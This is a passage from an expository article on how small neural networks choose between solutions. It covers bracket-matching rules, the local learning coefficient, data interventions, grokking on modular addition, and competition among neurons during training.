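Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers, 15 for each combination of settings. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the misordered strings, most fell into two clusters, one for each rule. A third cluster accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These models couldn't have used that shortcut on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer on half of the badly formed ones. The researchers suggest that a circuit from early in training remained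 in these models and affected only unfamiliar input.

Which rule a model learned depended on its depth, the random seed and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. One-layer models never learned nesting, and two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer models did. Weight decay favoured counting in models with one or three layers but nesting in models with two. If weight decay selects the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler must depend on the network implementing it.

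### A measure of simplicity

The local learning coefficient measures simplicity by how much a solution's weights can vary without raising the loss. Around a solution $w^*$, let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. The coefficient is

$$\lambda(w^*) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\,\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}.$$

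Consider losses that depend on two weights, restricted to a small square around the minimum:

| Loss | Weights within $\epsilon$ of the minimum | Reduction in area when $\epsilon$ halves | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | a disc | factor of 2 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | a strip, because $w_2$ is free | factor of 1.41 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4$ | a wider strip | factor of 1.19 | 1/4 |

A lower coefficient means that the solution needs less precise weights. Bayesian statistics turns this into a preference. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where the free energy is approximately

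$$F \approx n\,L(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\ln n.$$

If two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels, and the odds in favour of the one with the lower coefficient are about $n$ raised to the difference between the coefficients. For a million examples and a difference of 0.5, that is 1,000 to 1. But over the same million examples, the other solution would cancel those odds if its loss were only 0.000007 lower per example.

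The argument applies to training only if gradient descent tends to find solutions with high posterior probability. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. One reason for caution is that the posterior does not depend on the path training took. In Singh and colleagues' models, in-context learning dominated for millions of sequences before another strategy replaced it.

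### Changing the rule by changing the data

Wang and Murfet tested the idea on the bracket task. They measured susceptibilities, the responses to small shifts in the data, in 30 models that followed one rule or the other. This let them pick out strings expected to raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They then generated more strings of two kinds:

- "Almost nested" strings would be well formed except for two extra closing brackets at the end.
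- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and spend more of their length with too many closed than with too many open.

Both kinds break both rules, so adding them still leaves the data consistent with either rule. The researchers trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on misordered strings | Intended effect on the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.310 | none |
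| with almost nested strings | 0.004 | raise it for nesting |
| with almost equal strings | 0.497 | raise it for counting |

All 100 models trained with almost nested strings learned to count. In existing models, these strings raised the coefficient for nesting solutions and barely changed it for counting solutions, as predicted. The almost equal strings moved the models towards nesting, as intended, but the measured coefficients did not change as planned. They fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data changed the training set too much for a method based on small changes.

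The second result therefore supports the link between the relative coefficients and the rule that models learn, but not the method's ability to predict how data will change the coefficients. Both interventions also fit a more ordinary explanation, that each set of strings may simply have given more gradient to the check that rejects them most easily. An almost nested string goes wrong only at its end, where the final count reveals the error. In an almost equal string, the count is off by only two, but the order is wrong over much of its length. To distinguish this explanation from the Bayesian account, researchers would need strings for which the two make opposite predictions.

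The mixture of rules on the original data also gives a reason to doubt the Bayesian account. With a million examples and equal losses, the posterior would split 70:30 between the rules if their coefficients differed by just 0.06 or so, ignoring the smaller terms in the free energy. Unless the coefficients are that close, individual training runs don't behave like random draws from the posterior.

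### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, sums wrap around as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. A model receives $x$ and $y$ and must output the remainder of $x+y$ after division by $p$. If it trains on only some of the pairs, it can memorise them or learn a method that works for all pairs. Models often memorise first and only much later begin to answer unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

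In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that the general solution places numbers on a circle and adds them as rotations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the neurons of a two-layer network combine to do this. The weight from each number to a neuron follows a cosine wave, and so does the weight from the neuron to each possible answer. Let $\omega$ be the wave's frequency and $\phi$ its shift on the input side. If the neuron squares its input, trigonometry gives

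$$\big(\cos(\omega x+\phi)+\cos(\omega y+\phi)\big)^2 = 2\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)\big[1+\cos(\omega(x+y)+2\phi)\big].$$

The sum $x+y$ now appears inside a single cosine. The output wave has a shift of $2\phi$, so multiplying by it produces a term $\cos(\omega(x+y-j))$ for each possible answer $j$. This term is largest at the right answer. The other terms depend on $\phi$, and they cancel when many neurons with evenly spread shifts share a frequency. Adding up all the frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

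The factor with $x-y$ also produces smaller, false peaks at the remainders of $2x$ and $2y$ modulo $p$. For $p=23$, $x=9$ and $y=20$, the idealised circuit's logits are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer, 6, to 4.75 for the false peaks at 18 and 17, and to −1 for every other answer. The model gets the sum right because softmax amplifies these differences.

#### From memorising to the general circuit

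He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the 529 pairs for $p=23$, with strong weight decay. After memorising the training pairs, the network also correctly answered unseen pairs whose mirror image was in the training set, such as 20 + 9 when the set included 9 + 20. The network adds its two inputs together, so it gives the same output for either order, and these correct answers aren't evidence of the general method. In a random split of this size, about three quarters of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set.

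Each neuron in the memorising network already contained waves, with one leading frequency mixed with weaker ones, and this mixture fitted the training pairs. In the next stage, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay became the main influence and slowly brought test accuracy towards 100%. It can do this because the gradient nearly vanishes once the model fits its training data, so little counteracts the decay of weights that the predictions don't need. In this network, the general circuit formed from the memorised solution as weight decay removed parts of it.

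Grokking doesn't always require weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows this in a simpler classification problem, where one weak feature always indicates the right class and many others are noise. The model soon fits most training labels using the noise, and later learns the reliable feature. The weight on that feature is a product of two parameters, so it grows along the same kind of S-shaped curve as a two-part circuit.

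Too much weight decay prevents generalisation in this model. The contribution of the reliable feature approaches $1-\lambda_{\mathrm{wd}}/(\varepsilon q)$, or zero if this is negative. Here $\lambda_{\mathrm{wd}}$ is the weight decay, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the feature, and $q$ measures how much of the labels the noise can't fit. In one setting, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $q$ about 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 gives a contribution of 0.9, while 0.001 reduces it to zero. The result shows that a delay alone is poor evidence that weight decay caused the change, though it doesn't show that models would generalise on modular addition without weight decay.

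### A lottery or a race

Which frequency comes to dominate a neuron depends on the neuron's starting weights. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after the hypothesis that a large random network contains a small one that could learn the task alone from the same starting weights. Each frequency's ticket is its starting size and its misalignment, which is how far the output shift is from twice the input shift. The larger and better aligned a frequency already is, the faster it grows. With small starting weights, frequencies grow independently at first, and the one with the best combination of size and alignment outgrows the others.

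Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, studied competition between whole neurons in networks with one hidden layer. For each neuron, the data define a target direction for its incoming weights. If $\delta$ is now the angle between the weights and this target, the neuron's strength $a$ grows approximately as

$$a(t) \propto e^{g\,t\cos\delta},$$

where $g$ combines the learning rate and the strength of the signal. With $g=1$, a neuron with a cosine of 0.9 gains a factor of $e^3$, about 20, over one with a cosine of 0.6 after 10 units of time. Once the leading neurons begin to solve the task, the error falls, and with it the gradient for every other neuron in the group.

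The two accounts agree that early in training, exponential growth turns small initial differences into large ones. Pinson adds that neurons that get ahead stop the others from catching up. This resembles the competition theorem, where memorising pairs removes the gradient that would have trained induction. Predictions from the starting weights are also limited, because some groups of neurons learn later than others, and target directions can move after the loss drops, which gives neurons with poor starting weights another chance to learn.

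In experiments on small images, the starting angle predicted final strength well when the initial weights were very small. With initial weights of a more usual size, the exponential pattern was weaker, but the early angles still correlated with final strength. Neither paper studied attention heads. Heads seem harder to predict, because in the three-layer induction models a circuit's success depended on the starting strength of competing circuits as well as its own.

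### Inputs that tell the circuits apart

Behavioural tests can distinguish circuits only on inputs where the circuits produce different outputs, such as swapped labels, misordered brackets, unseen sums or, for induction, repeated random tokens.

Unfamiliar inputs can also activate a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use, as with the models that used only the first bracket. The effects of ablation also depend on the inputs. When Li and colleagues forced every head to attend evenly to all earlier positions, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on misordered strings were large. The correlation between the two effects across models was only 0.24. Backup circuits may compensate on familiar strings but fail on others, so a report of an ablation needs to specify the inputs as well as the type of ablation.

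Attention patterns were a better predictor of which rule a model had learned. Some heads marked the positions where a string had closed more brackets than it had opened. Models with heads that did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on misordered ones. But in models with the most common type of these heads, removing the attention patterns made the nesting rule work better.

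A three-layer model has three possible induction circuits. If each works perfectly, they give the same outputs even on unfamiliar inputs, so telling them apart requires examining the weights or ablating individual layers.
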